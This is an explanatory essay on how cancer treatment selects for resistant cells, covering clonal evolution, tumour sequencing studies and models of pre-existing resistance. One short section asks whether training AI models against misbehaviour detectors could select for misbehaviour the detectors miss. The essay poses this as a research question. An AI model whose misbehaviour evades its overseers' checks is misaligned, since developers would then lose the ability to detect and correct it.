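# Therapy resistance in cancer, and whether correcting AI systems selects for hidden failures

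## How can treatment make a cancer harder to treat?

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's cells multiply without the usual restraints and spread into other tissue. Many treatments shrink a tumour by killing most of its cells. Therapy resistance is the ability of cancer cells to survive and multiply despite treatment. Some cancers resist from the first dose, and others shrink for months and then grow back while the patient is still taking the drug.

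*Dissecting Therapeutic Resistance to RAF Inhibition in Melanoma by Tumor Genomic Profiling* (Wagle, Emery and colleagues, 2011) describes one such patient, a 38-year-old man with melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. It had spread as many small lumps under his skin. The cancer carried a mutation in a gene called BRAF, and his doctors gave him vemurafenib, a drug that blocks the protein made from the mutated gene. The lumps had shrunk dramatically after 15 weeks, but they were back by week 23. Wagle and colleagues sequenced 138 cancer genes in the returned tumour and found a mutation in another gene, MEK1, that they had not found in a sample taken before treatment.

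BRAF and MEK1 are proteins in a chain that carries the signal to divide. The BRAF mutation keeps the chain switched on, vemurafenib interrupts it at BRAF, and the altered MEK1 protein restores the signal further down. In laboratory tests, the MEK1 mutation protected cells against both drugs that block BRAF and drugs that block MEK itself. The cancer had become harder to treat because vemurafenib had stopped working and drugs that block MEK had probably become less useful too.

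His mutation is uncommon. The review *Molecular Basis of BRAF Inhibitor Resistance in Melanoma* puts mutations in MEK1 and the related gene MEK2 at about 7 per cent of melanomas that have become resistant to such drugs. *The genetic landscape of clinical resistance to RAF inhibition in metastatic melanoma* (Van Allen and colleagues, 2014) found many different genetic changes behind resistance, most of which switched the same signalling chain back on. In three cases, a single biopsy contained more than one of these changes.

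### What happened among the cells

A cell divides by copying its DNA and splitting into two daughter cells. A mutation is a lasting change in the DNA, caused by a copying error or damage, that the cell passes on to its descendants. A clone is all the cells descended from one ancestor cell, and a subclone is a group of those cells that share later mutations. The man's melanoma was presumably one clone, marked by the BRAF mutation, and the cells that also carried the MEK1 mutation were a subclone.

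Fitness here means how fast a type of cell multiplies, net of deaths, in a given environment. The MEK1 mutation may have given cells little or no advantage without vemurafenib, but it let them grow in the presence of the drug, when they would otherwise have died. Selection is the change in a population that occurs when its members differ in fitness and pass those differences on to their descendants.

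A calculation with invented numbers shows how selection produces a tumour that shrinks and then returns. The tumour starts with a billion cells that a drug can kill and a thousand that resist it. In each time step, the drug halves the number of sensitive cells while the resistant cells double.

| Step | Sensitive cells | Resistant cells | Whole tumour | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 million | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 0.0001% |
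| 5 | 31 million | 32,000 | 31 million | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.98 million | 1.02 million | 2 million | 51% |
| 15 | 31,000 | 33 million | 33 million | 99.9% |
| 20 | 950 | 1,049 million | 1,049 million | over 99.99% |

At step 5 the tumour has lost 97 per cent of its cells and the treatment would look successful on a scan, but the resistant cells have already multiplied 32-fold. By step 20 the tumour is back to its original size, and almost none of its cells are sensitive to the drug. The calculation assumes a thousand resistant cells at step 0, though resistant cells that arose early in treatment would produce much the same curve. It also leaves out competition between sensitive and resistant cells. Killing the sensitive cells can make the resistant ones grow faster, which ecologists call competitive release.

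A tumour's make-up also changes through drift, the rise or fall of a clone by chance, without any difference in fitness. *Clonal Evolution in Cancer* (Greaves and Maley, 2012) reports that cancer cells double in about 1 to 2 days but tumours in about 60 to 200, so cell deaths must nearly equal cell births. If cells divide every 2 days and the tumour doubles every 100, a new mutant with no advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting line in the simplest model, where each cell divides or dies at random at constant rates. A resistance mutation can therefore arise and disappear many times before any drug gives it an advantage.

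The same course of events can occur outside a patient. *Recovery of phospho-ERK activity allows melanoma cells to escape from BRAF inhibitor therapy* describes an experiment in which researchers kept two lines of melanoma cells for two months in PLX4720, a close chemical relative of vemurafenib, and added fresh drug twice a week. After an initial wave of cell death, a limited number of cells remained. These began to regrow after more than 28 days, eventually filled the culture and kept dividing in the drug. A dish has no immune system or blood supply, so the drug and the differences among the cells were enough to produce resistance. The researchers looked for mutations in two stretches of MEK1 and found none in either line, so something else made these cells resistant.

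### Does a tumour meet the conditions for evolution?

Evolution by selection requires that the members of a population differ, that their offspring inherit some of the differences, and that the inherited differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the conditions this general form, and Greaves applied them to cancer in *Cancer stem cells as ‘units of selection’*, defining fitness as survival and reproduction. Resources need not be scarce, but the essay *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* points out that scarcity amplifies the effect of the differences.

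Tumour cells vary because mutations keep arising and because many tumours have unstable chromosomes. When a cell divides, its daughter cells inherit its DNA, including any mutations, and often also the chemical marks that help to set which genes are active. Some cells also reproduce more than others, most obviously when a drug kills some and not others.

Inheritance is the condition that researchers have most often taken for granted. *Cancer cell lines show high heritability for motility but not generation time* calls it a reasonable assumption that researchers have rarely tested directly. The study found that cells passed on their tendency to move, but the time they took to divide was not highly heritable. This is a problem for any account in which faster-dividing cells gradually take over a tumour. It is less of a problem for drug resistance, because there the cells differ in whether they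 live or die, and the descendants of the survivors in the dish kept growing in the drug.

Philosophers of biology have raised wider doubts. Germain, in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, concluded that cancer cells meet the minimal requirements for natural selection but are not a paradigm case of it. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, objected that natural selection among precancerous cells has proved hard to demonstrate and that some stages of cancer have little to do with genetic change. They noted that the gene networks that drive a cell to multiply often restrain it too, so a single cancer mutation may give the cell no net advantage. These objections mainly concern how cancers begin and progress, and Bertolaso and Dieli accepted that selection may matter more once cell numbers are large. The evidence for selection is better in relapse under a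 drug, because researchers can compare cells from before treatment with those that grow despite it.

The claim applies to the cells inside a tumour, which evolve, and not to whole tumours. *A new perspective on tumor progression*, which disputes the purely Darwinian account, points out that whole tumours do not show heritable variation in fitness.

### From Nowell's proposal to therapy as selection

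Peter Nowell, a pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the evolutionary account in 1976. He proposed in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* that most tumours begin with a single cell, citing several kinds of evidence. In many tumours, all the cells share the same abnormal chromosomes. Some women carry a different version of the gene for one enzyme on each X chromosome. Each cell uses only one X, so their normal tissue contains both versions of the enzyme, but their tumours typically contain only one. Tumours of plasma cells, which make antibodies, almost always produce a single antibody.

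In Nowell's model, a change in one cell partly frees it from the normal controls on growth. Its descendants multiply and, because they are genetically unstable, keep producing variants. Nearly all the variants die, either because they have some metabolic disadvantage or because the immune system destroys them. Occasionally one has a further advantage, and its descendants become the main population until a fitter variant appears. His clearest human example was chronic granulocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer now usually called chronic myeloid leukaemia. In 85 to 90 per cent of typical cases, the cells carry one characteristic altered chromosome. The disease stays fairly mild for several years, and when it turns aggressive, doctors often find a new dominant subpopulation with additional chromosome changes.

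Nowell conceded that this correlation did not prove cause. Some of his contemporaries thought that drug-resistant cells arose through changes in how genes are expressed rather than in the genes themselves, and he used "mutant" loosely to cover both. He listed therapy among the influences on a tumour's evolution, and he was more confident that a tumour would keep producing sublines "resistant to whatever therapeutic modality the physician introduces". He thought each patient's advanced cancer might need its own treatment, and that even this might fail.

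Thirty-six years later, Greaves and Maley restated the theory, drawing on DNA sequencing. By then researchers distinguished driver mutations, which raise a cell's fitness, from passenger mutations, which do not affect it. Passengers spread only through drift or because they sit in the same cells as a driver. Tumours had also turned out to have branched family trees, in which older subclones survive beside newer ones instead of simply being replaced by them. Greaves and Maley thought Nowell had envisaged this.

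They also gave therapy a central place, describing drugs and radiation as a potent source of "artificial" selection, Darwin's term for what breeders do, although here the selected trait is unwanted. Treatment kills large numbers of cells, and any variant that can withstand it multiplies, using the space and nutrients left behind. Many cancer drugs also damage DNA, so surviving cells may carry new mutations.

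Selection during treatment can be much stronger than selection in an untreated tumour. Greaves and Maley cite an estimate that a driver mutation raises fitness by only 0.4 per cent on average, from a model that Bozic and colleagues fitted to brain and pancreatic tumours. A clone with that advantage over its neighbours in each cell generation would need about 1,150 generations to grow from 1 per cent of a tumour to half. In the table above, resistant cells went from one in a million to half in ten steps. The 0.4 per cent is rough, since the model ignores how cells are arranged in space, and the rates in the table are invented, but even a much weaker drug would select far more strongly than an untreated tumour does.

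A drug that kills no cells does not select for resistance to being killed. Greaves and Maley observe that when a resistant clone expands under treatment, this shows the treatment was eliminating the cells that lacked the resistance. This kind of relapse is a by-product of a drug that works on most of the tumour.

### Kinds of drug and measures of success

Which variants gain depends on how the treatment works. Chemotherapy poisons dividing cells, often by damaging their DNA. Healthy tissues also contain dividing cells, so side effects limit the dose. Cells that pump the drug out or repair their DNA well have a better chance of surviving. A targeted drug blocks a particular protein that the cancer depends on. Vemurafenib, for example, acts strongly on melanoma cell lines with the common BRAF mutation but not on lines with the normal gene. Targeted drugs favour cells in which the target has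 changed or another protein carries the signal instead. Hormone therapy lowers or blocks a hormone that the cancer needs to grow, such as oestrogen in many breast cancers and testosterone in prostate cancer. It favours cells that can grow with little or none of the hormone. Nowell had already noted that tumours of hormone-dependent tissue tend to become independent of the hormone as they progress.

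Doctors estimate tumour burden, the total amount of cancer in the body, from scans or from substances in the blood. Remission means the signs of cancer have shrunk (partial) or disappeared (complete). Relapse means the cancer has returned or begun to grow again after a remission. A great many living cancer cells can remain after a complete remission, because scans miss small deposits.

Clinical trials use several measures to compare groups of patients. Overall survival is the time from the start of the trial, usually from random assignment to a treatment, until death from any cause. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other, so a value below 1 favours the group in the numerator.

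*Improved Survival with Vemurafenib in Melanoma with BRAF V600E Mutation* (Chapman, Hauschild and colleagues, 2011) reports the trial that established vemurafenib, which randomly assigned 675 patients to that drug or to dacarbazine, a chemotherapy drug. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.26, so these events occurred at about a quarter of the rate in patients on vemurafenib as in those on dacarbazine. The hazard ratio for death was 0.37, and at six months 84 per cent of the vemurafenib group were alive, against 64 per cent of the dacarbazine group. Tumours shrank enough to count as a response in 48 per cent of the assessable patients on vemurafenib and 5 per cent of those on dacarbazine.

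These are very good results for a cancer drug, but a hazard ratio compares two groups and does not show how long either did well. Median progression-free survival was 5.3 months on vemurafenib and 1.6 months on dacarbazine. The man with the MEK1 mutation, who relapsed at 23 weeks, was close to the vemurafenib median. Of the 106 patients whose tumours responded to vemurafenib, only 2 had a complete response. The survival figures were also early, because median follow-up was under four months in both groups when the trial's monitoring board recommended letting patients on dacarbazine switch.

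### The question about AI systems

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also act repeatedly against the faults they can detect. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts those weights so that the model's outputs score better on a chosen measure. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A misbehaviour detector is any test, classifier or review that flags unwanted conduct by a model. Developers can use a detector to decide which checkpoints to discard, or they can train a model until the detector flags it less often. Repeated rounds of this could produce models that misbehave less, or models whose remaining misbehaviour is the kind that the detectors miss.

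## How varied are the cells of one tumour?

A tumour that grew from one cell can contain many subclones by the time a doctor finds it. Researchers use multi-region sequencing to work out how the subclones are related. They take samples from several parts of the tumour, read the DNA in each, and compare it with DNA from the patient's normal tissue to see which mutations the cancer has acquired. Cells inherit their ancestors' mutations, so researchers can work out where the lineages split from which mutations the regions share.

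Suppose a tumour has three regions and six mutations, A to F.

| Mutation | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | yes | no |
| F | no | no | yes |

Mutations A and B are in every region, so they probably arose before the lineages separated. They form the trunk of the family tree, and the other four are branch mutations. C is only in regions 1 and 2, so those regions share an ancestor that region 3 does not have. D then arose in region 1's lineage and E in region 2's, while F arose separately in region 3's.

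A doctor who takes a single biopsy, from region 1, will find A, B, C and D but miss E and F. Cells have two copies of most chromosomes, so a mutation on one copy in every cancer cell appears in half of the cancer DNA at that position. All four mutations could appear at that level in region 1, and the doctor would then wrongly conclude that every cell in the tumour carries C and D. A drug that works only on cells with C would not affect region 3.

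In real tumours, one region may contain two subclones, and a cell can lose a mutation along with the piece of chromosome that carries it.

### Trees from kidney and lung tumours

In *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing*, Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues (2012) gave an early demonstration that mutations differ between regions of one patient's kidney cancer. They studied four patients whose cancer had spread, and sequenced the protein-coding DNA of many regions in two of them. In the first patient they found 128 mutations, of which 40 were in every region, 59 in several and 29 in only one. A single biopsy revealed 70 on average, about 55 per cent of the total. One main branch of the cancer's evolutionary tree led to the metastases, the tumours it had seeded elsewhere, and another led to most of the original tumour. Across the two patients, 63 to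 69 per cent of the mutations were missing from at least one region.

The patients had taken a drug called everolimus for six weeks before surgery. Biopsies from before the first patient's treatment already showed both main branches, so the drug did not create those two. Missed mutations could also make regions look more different than they are, so Gerlinger and colleagues sequenced two regions again in much greater depth. They found only two mutations that they had missed the first time.

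The same group later studied ten kidney cancers of this type. According to the review *Tumour Cell Heterogeneity*, 67 per cent of the protein-changing mutations differed between sampling sites, and the researchers found more variety as they analysed more biopsies. The percentage therefore depends on how many samples are taken, and it also depends on the type of cancer. *Recurrent chromosomal gains and heterogeneous driver mutations characterise papillary renal cancer evolution* reports an average of 20.6 per cent (range 5 to 49) in four patients with another type of kidney cancer.

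The largest set of trees comes from TRACERx, a British project that follows people with non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind, from diagnosis to cure or relapse. In *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx*, Frankell, Dietzen and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,644 tumour regions from the first 421 patients, whose cancers surgeons could all remove. They could build trees for 401 tumours, which had an average of 4.2 driver mutations on the trunk and 2.8 on the branches. The patients had received no cancer drugs before surgery, so treatment had not caused this variety.

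*The Emerging Importance of Tumor Genomics in Operable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Lengel, Connolly and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first 100 TRACERx patients, 76 per cent of branch mutations would have looked like trunk mutations if each tumour had been sampled with a single biopsy instead of in several regions.

### Changes larger than a single mutation

The mutations counted so far are mostly point mutations, which alter one or a few letters of DNA. Cells also gain and lose whole chromosomes or long pieces of them. When a dividing cell divides its chromosomes unevenly, one daughter cell gets an extra copy and the other is a copy short, which changes the dose of hundreds of genes at once. According to Mubin, Alnukhali and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance*, moderate instability of this kind helps tumours adapt,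 but too much kills the cells.

A cell can also double its entire set of chromosomes, for example by copying them and then failing to divide. The spare copies help its descendants survive later losses. Frankell and colleagues found at least one such doubling in 77 per cent of the lung tumours. In 19 per cent a doubling was confined to a branch, and in 10 per cent separate branches had doubled independently. In 24 of the 39 tumours with these parallel doublings, every region had doubled the same number of times, so simply counting doublings in each region would have wrongly placed the event on the trunk.

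Some tumours carry extra copies of genes on small circles of DNA outside the chromosomes. A dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart by an attachment point called the centromere. The circles have no centromere, so each one ends up in either daughter cell largely by chance. If a cell copies ten circles to make twenty and each goes to a daughter at random, about one division in four splits them 13 to 7 or more unevenly. Within a few generations, some cells can have many circles and others hardly any. When the circles carry a gene that drives growth, the cells differ greatly in how much of its protein they make, even if their chromosomes are identical.

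Frankell and colleagues tested whether several measures of variety among a tumour's cells were linked to disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. A hazard ratio above 1 points to a worse outcome, and a confidence interval that includes 1 is compatible with no link.

| Feature of the tumour | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Genome doubling on a branch, against no doubling | 1.63 | 1.08–2.47 |
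| Genome doubling on the trunk only, against no doubling | 1.04 | 0.73–1.49 |
| Large recent growth of a subclone, against little | 1.70 | 1.27–2.28 |
| High variety in chromosome copies, against low | 1.38 | 1.03–1.83 |
| High variety in mutations, against low | 0.85 | 0.64–1.13 |

The best predictor of relapse was a subclone that had recently grown to fill much of a tumour region. Of the three linked measures, only this one still predicted relapse after the researchers adjusted for the other two and for cancer stage, age, smoking and treatment after surgery (hazard ratio 1.53). Simply having many different mutations did not predict relapse. Among patients who relapsed, high variation in chromosome copy number was associated with earlier relapse and with spread outside the chest. These figures concern cancer that returned after surgery, so they do not directly measure drug resistance.

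### How much of the variety is selected?

Branches can form without selection, because mutations accumulate whether or not they help the cell. In 2016 Williams and colleagues argued that about a third of tumours evolve neutrally once they have started to grow, meaning that their subclones do not differ in fitness. Sud and Houlston (2026) review the dispute in *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology*.

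The argument depends on how common each mutation should be. Suppose that every new cell acquires ten mutations, that none affects fitness and that no cell dies. The two cells from the first division have 20 new mutations between them, and each mutation ends up in half of the tumour's cells. The four cells of the next generation have 40 more, each in a quarter of the tumour, and the next eight have 80, each in an eighth. So 20 mutations are in at least half of the cells, 60 in at least a quarter and 140 in at least an eighth. The number of mutations present in at least a fraction *f* of the cells is 20 × (1/*f* − 1), which is a straight line when plotted against 1/*f*. If one subclone outgrows the rest, all the mutations in its founding cell become more common together, and the line should bend.

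Williams and colleagues looked for the straight line in 904 tumours of 14 cancer types. They classed a tumour as neutral if its fit to the line scored at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, and about 32 per cent of the tumours met that threshold.

Critics replied that tumours under selection can pass this test too. Sud and Houlston report that Tarabichi and colleagues showed that tumours with two to four subclones, differing in fitness by 1 to 5 per cent, can score between 0.90 and 0.99. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that far fewer tumours counted as neutral after a correction for extra and missing pieces of chromosome. Shallow sequencing adds noise that smooths out the bends. An extra copy of a stretch of DNA can cause the opposite error by making a harmless mutation look like part of an expanding subclone.

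Bozic, Paterson and Waclaw (2019), in *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies*, identified a more basic problem with the test. In their model, a subclone with an advantage is usually either still rare or already close to taking over. The test examines only intermediate frequencies, and such a subclone is unlikely to be in that range when the biopsy is taken. They concluded that the test considerably overestimates the number of neutral tumours, so the 32 per cent figure is probably too high.

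TRACERx provides evidence that does not depend on the shape of that line. Some mutations change a protein, while others are silent because the altered DNA still codes for the same protein. Researchers can estimate how many of each would arise by chance. If a gene has more protein-changing mutations than expected from its silent ones, cells with those mutations have presumably left more descendants. In adenocarcinoma, the most common type in the study, Frankell and colleagues found this excess among branch mutations in 22 of 40 frequently mutated cancer genes. The 22 included *TP53* and *KRAS*, which researchers usually associate with the start of a tumour.

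The signal of selection was strongest for branch mutations that had spread to every cancer cell in at least one region. Among these, protein-changing mutations in cancer genes were 2.09 times as common as chance would predict, which implies that selection accounts for about half of them. The ratio for other branch mutations was 1.33. Because the method pools many patients, it shows that selection acts on these genes but not how many tumours it affects.

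Convergent evolution, in which separate branches independently acquire the same change, is a further sign of selection. In the first of the kidney cancers, Gerlinger and colleagues found three different mutations in the gene *SETD2* in different parts of the tumour. Every region had already lost one copy of the gene, and each mutation appeared to disable the remaining copy. If 128 mutations fell at random among 20,000 equally large genes, the chance that at least one gene would receive three would be about one in a thousand. *SETD2* is longer than most genes, which makes repeated mutations somewhat more likely, but a second gene in this tumour, *KDM5C*, also had three.

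Distinguishing mutations from subclones resolves much of the disagreement. Most mutations in a tumour are passengers, but some subclones grow because they carry a driver mutation. Sud and Houlston see neutral growth and strong selection as two ends of a range, and think a tumour's position on it can change over time or differ between regions of the tumour.

### When a drug arrives

Neutral variety matters for treatment because a mutation that was neutral beforehand, as the melanoma patient's MEK1 mutation may have been, can protect a cell from the drug. Rare mutations far outnumber common ones in the invented neutral tumour above, where only 20 mutations are in at least half of the cells but about 20,000 are in at least one cell in a thousand. Neutral growth may also preserve more lineages, since no fitter subclone displaces them. *Pan-cancer inference of intra-tumor heterogeneity* reports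 that tumours with features of neutral evolution had higher branching scores in eight cancer types and lower scores in none. Resistance is therefore not unlikely just because a tumour looks neutral.

A drug puts all the branches under the same pressure, and several may become resistant independently. The melanoma biopsies that contained more than one resistance change are probably examples. Gerlinger and colleagues cite a similar finding by Shah and colleagues, who reported in 2002 that several different mutations in the target of imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, had made separate clones resistant. This convergent evolution of resistance complicates the choice of a second drug, because one that overcomes one mutation may have no effect on cells with another.

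Treatment can either reduce or increase a tumour's diversity. *Genome-level selection in tumors as a universal marker of resistance to therapy* (Persi, Sudalagunta and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which treatment mainly favoured resistant subclones that were already present, leaving fewer clones. It also notes that breast cancer metastases after therapy typically have more mutations and more varied clones than early breast cancer. In small-cell lung cancer, treatment seems to increase the diversity of clones, which *A Darwinian Perspective on Tumor Evolution* (Carnero, 2026) connects with the disease's typically rapid relapse. A fall in diversity can be followed by a rise, as a few surviving cells grow into a large population and accumulate new mutations.

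Persi and colleagues calculated the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations across all of each tumour's protein-coding genes. They compared samples from before and after treatment in five groups of patients whose cancers had become resistant. After treatment, the ratio tended to move towards 1, the value expected without selection. The shift was clear in 89 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and patients whose ratios were near 1 or moving towards it died sooner. It was weaker, and not statistically significant by the usual threshold, in childhood leukaemia and bladder cancer, with 16 patients each. The shift could also have arisen because extreme values of a noisy measure tend to be less extreme when measured again. Untreated tumours did not show the same shift, which counts against that explanation, although in the main comparison they were different types of cancer.

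*The evolutionary pattern of mutations in glioblastoma reveals therapy-mediated selection*, an earlier study, seems to contradict this. It used the straight-line test on a small number of tumours and found a neutral pattern before treatment and a shift away from it afterwards. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be correct. When a drug strongly favours a cell with one resistance mutation, that cell's descendants also inherit all its passenger mutations. These passengers can keep the ratio for the whole tumour close to 1 despite strong selection for the resistance mutation.

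## Are resistant cells present before treatment begins?

A sample of the melanoma patient's tumour from before he started vemurafenib did not contain the MEK1 mutation that his relapsed tumour had. Perhaps no cell carried the mutation then, or perhaps a few did but were not in the sample. Resistance is pre-existing if some cells carry it before treatment begins, and acquired if it first arises during treatment. Doctors also use "acquired resistance" for any relapse after a response, whatever its origin, but here the phrase has the narrower meaning.

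### Luria and Delbrück's experiment

Biologists faced the same question about bacteria. When they add a virus to a cloudy culture of bacteria, the virus destroys most of the cells and the liquid clears within hours. It often turns cloudy again later with bacteria that the virus cannot infect. Some researchers thought that contact with the virus had made a few bacteria resistant. Others thought that those bacteria were already resistant through mutation and the virus had only killed the rest. Testing the survivors could not show who was right, because their descendants would be resistant either way.

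Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, saw that the two explanations predict different numbers of resistant cells. Suppose one bacterium divides into 1,024 cells over ten rounds, and a mutation makes one new cell resistant along the way. If this happens in the first round, the culture ends up with 512 resistant cells. A mutation in the fifth round leaves 32, and one in the last round leaves a single cell. Early mutations are rare because there are few cells to mutate, so most cultures will have few or no resistant cells, but an occasional culture will have a great many.

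If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving when the virus arrives. Cultures of equal size should then have similar numbers of survivors, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) should be about equal to the mean.

Luria and Delbrück grew separate cultures of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, starting each from only 50 to 500 cells so that it was unlikely to contain a resistant cell at first. They then spread the bacteria on plates covered with virus and counted the colonies that grew. To check the method, they also took repeated samples from a single culture, which should give similar counts whether resistance arises before exposure to the virus or in response to it.

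| What they compared | Mean count | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 10 samples from a second culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 10 samples from a third culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Of the 87 separate cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria and 17 had one, but four had more than 200. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, nearly all the counts would have been between about 12 and 45, and a count of zero would have been practically impossible.

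Luria and Delbrück also used the cultures without resistant bacteria to estimate the mutation rate. If cultures have *m* mutations on average and the mutations occur independently, the share of cultures with none is exp(−*m*). A third of the cultures had none, so *m* was about 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, which takes about 240 million divisions, so a resistance mutation occurred roughly once in 220 million divisions.

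The standard deviation of the counts, which is the square root of the variance, was 2.8 times the mean in this experiment, while their theory predicted 1.5 times. They suggested that bacteria might mutate more often while growing quickly, which would make early mutations and large resistant clones more common. The wide variation shows that many mutations occurred before the bacteria met the virus, but a few bacteria could still have become resistant on contact without being noticed.

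Luria and Delbrück did not claim that all resistance arises this way. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that Luria and Delbrück's strain happened to lack a working CRISPR-Cas system, which lets some bacteria acquire heritable immunity from contact with a virus. About half of bacteria are thought to have such a system, and the results would probably have been less clear with one of these bacteria.

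### The chance that a tumour already contains resistance

A tumour that grows from one cell resembles one of these cultures, except that many of its cells die as it grows. Iwasa, Nowak and Michor (2006), in *Evolution of resistance during clonal expansion*, calculated the chance that such a tumour contains resistant cells by the time it reaches a given size. If resistant and sensitive cells multiply equally fast without the drug, the chance is

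P = 1 − exp(−*uNF*), where *F* = (1/*q*) ln(1/(1 − *q*)).

Here *u* is the chance of a resistance mutation at each division, *N* is the number of cells in the tumour, and *q* is the death rate divided by the division rate. *F* corrects for cell death. As *q* approaches zero, *F* approaches 1 and the formula becomes 1 − exp(−*uN*). This is the same calculation that Luria and Delbrück used for cultures with no resistant bacteria, and Iwasa and colleagues confirm that their model matches the earlier one in this case.

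Cell death means that a tumour needs more divisions to reach a given size, which gives it more chances to mutate, but it also eliminates some resistant lines before anyone finds the tumour. Let *y* be the tumour's size at some earlier time as a fraction of its present size. A resistant line that began then is still alive with probability (1 − *q*)/(1 − *qy*). As *y* increases by a small amount d*y*, the tumour undergoes *N*d*y*/(1 − *q*) divisions. Multiplying the two gives *N*d*y*/(1 − *qy*), and adding this up from *y* = 0 to *y* = 1 gives *NF*.

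*Mathematical models of targeted cancer therapy* (Abbott and Michor, 2006) states the result for equal fitness in different symbols, and its expression becomes this one when rewritten in terms of *q*. *Evolution of resistance and progression to disease during clonal expansion of cancer* (Durrett and Moseley, 2009) derives the more general formula in a different way. Durrett and Moseley found that the original proof was not completely rigorous, because it treated some related quantities as independent, but that this evidently made no significant difference.

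The table is for a tumour of a billion cells, about a cubic centimetre in volume, and a mutation rate of one in a billion divisions, so *uN* = 1.

| Deaths per division (*q*) | *F* | Chance that resistant cells are present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 92% |
| 0.98 | 3.99 | 98% |

The last row is close to the earlier example of a tumour that takes 100 days to double even though its cells divide every 2 days.

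The higher percentages overstate the danger somewhat. When *q* is 0.9, a resistant cell has only a 10 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, so many of the resistant cells present at diagnosis will die out. The tumour has undergone *N*/(1 − *q*) divisions, and each new resistant cell founds a lasting line with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected number of lasting lines is *uN* whatever the death rate. The chance of at least one is therefore 63 per cent in every row. This assumes that resistant cells divide and die at the same rates during treatment as before it. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* makes the same assumption in its model.

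The mutation rate and the number of cells matter more. One in a billion is a low estimate for a change to a single letter of DNA, and for many drugs, any one of several such changes gives resistance. If ten different mutations would each give resistance, *u* is ten times as large and the chance of a lasting resistant line is over 99.99 per cent. Even at the lower rate, a patient with three separate tumours of this size has a 95 per cent chance of a lasting resistant line in at least one of them. Because the mutations occur at random, two otherwise identical tumours in the same patient may respond differently.

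The formula also assumes that resistance neither helps nor harms cells before treatment. Iwasa and colleagues found that if resistant cells multiply more slowly than the others, their expected number in tumours that contain resistance levels off as the tumour grows. If they multiply faster, this expected number keeps rising as a power of the tumour's size.

### Applying the calculation to a cancer of the gut

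In *Why tyrosine kinase inhibitor resistance is common in advanced gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, Tomasetti, Demetri and Parmigiani (2013) applied a similar formula to tumours that grow in the muscle wall of the gut. Most of these tumours depend on a mutated growth protein, often KIT, which the drug imatinib blocks. Few patients relapse within six months of starting treatment, but at least half develop resistance within two years.

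Tomasetti and colleagues chose figures that would make pre-existing resistance look unlikely. They assumed ten possible resistance mutations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising per cell division, and half a billion cancer cells per cubic centimetre. They counted only the 0.62 per cent of cells that might renew themselves indefinitely, and ignored cell death. A tumour 2 centimetres across has about 13 million such cells, which gives a 12 per cent chance of pre-existing resistance. At 6 centimetres it has about 350 million, and the chance is 97 per cent. The 0.62 per cent comes from a study of mouse stomachs, so these chances are uncertain, but a higher share of self-renewing cells would make pre-existing resistance more likely.

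They compared this with a trial of 147 patients on imatinib, three quarters of whom had tumours more than 7 centimetres across. Only about 20 per cent of the patients were still free of progression after five and a half years, and patients with smaller tumours had done better. Both findings fit pre-existing resistance, but neither rules out resistance that arises during treatment. Larger tumours have more cells that can mutate during treatment, so they should relapse more often whichever origin is more common.

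The same difficulty affects the evidence from chronic myeloid leukaemia. Abbott and Michor report that 12 per cent of patients who started imatinib within a year of diagnosis developed detectable resistance within two years. The figure was 32 per cent for those who started later in the mild phase and 62 per cent for those whose disease had begun to accelerate. In the later groups, the leukaemia had more time to produce resistant cells before treatment, but it may also have kept producing them faster during treatment.

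### Resistance mutations in colorectal cancer

More direct evidence comes from testing for particular mutations before, during and after treatment. Some patients with colorectal cancer receive cetuximab or panitumumab, antibodies that block EGFR, a cell-surface protein that receives growth signals. The RAS genes KRAS and NRAS make proteins that pass these signals on inside the cell. Certain mutations keep these proteins active even when an antibody has blocked EGFR. According to the review *Primary and acquired resistance to EGFR-targeted therapies in colorectal cancer*, about 40 to 45 per cent of colorectal cancers have a KRAS mutation in the region that doctors first learned to test. American and European regulators approved the antibodies only for patients without such a mutation.

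Diaz, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *The molecular evolution of acquired resistance to targeted EGFR blockade in colorectal cancers*, studied patients who took panitumumab. They looked for KRAS mutations in tumour DNA circulating in the blood, and found them during treatment in some patients whose tumours had tested negative at the start. Using a mathematical model to work backwards from the amount of mutant DNA, they concluded that the mutant cells had been present before the first dose. This conclusion depends on the model's growth rates, because cells that grew faster than it assumes could have arisen later.

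*Epidermal growth factor receptor mutation mediates cross-resistance to panitumumab and cetuximab* also reports RAS mutations that emerged with treatment, found by blood tests in about a third of 27 patients. The tests detect a mutation only once it is common enough, which can be long after it first arose.

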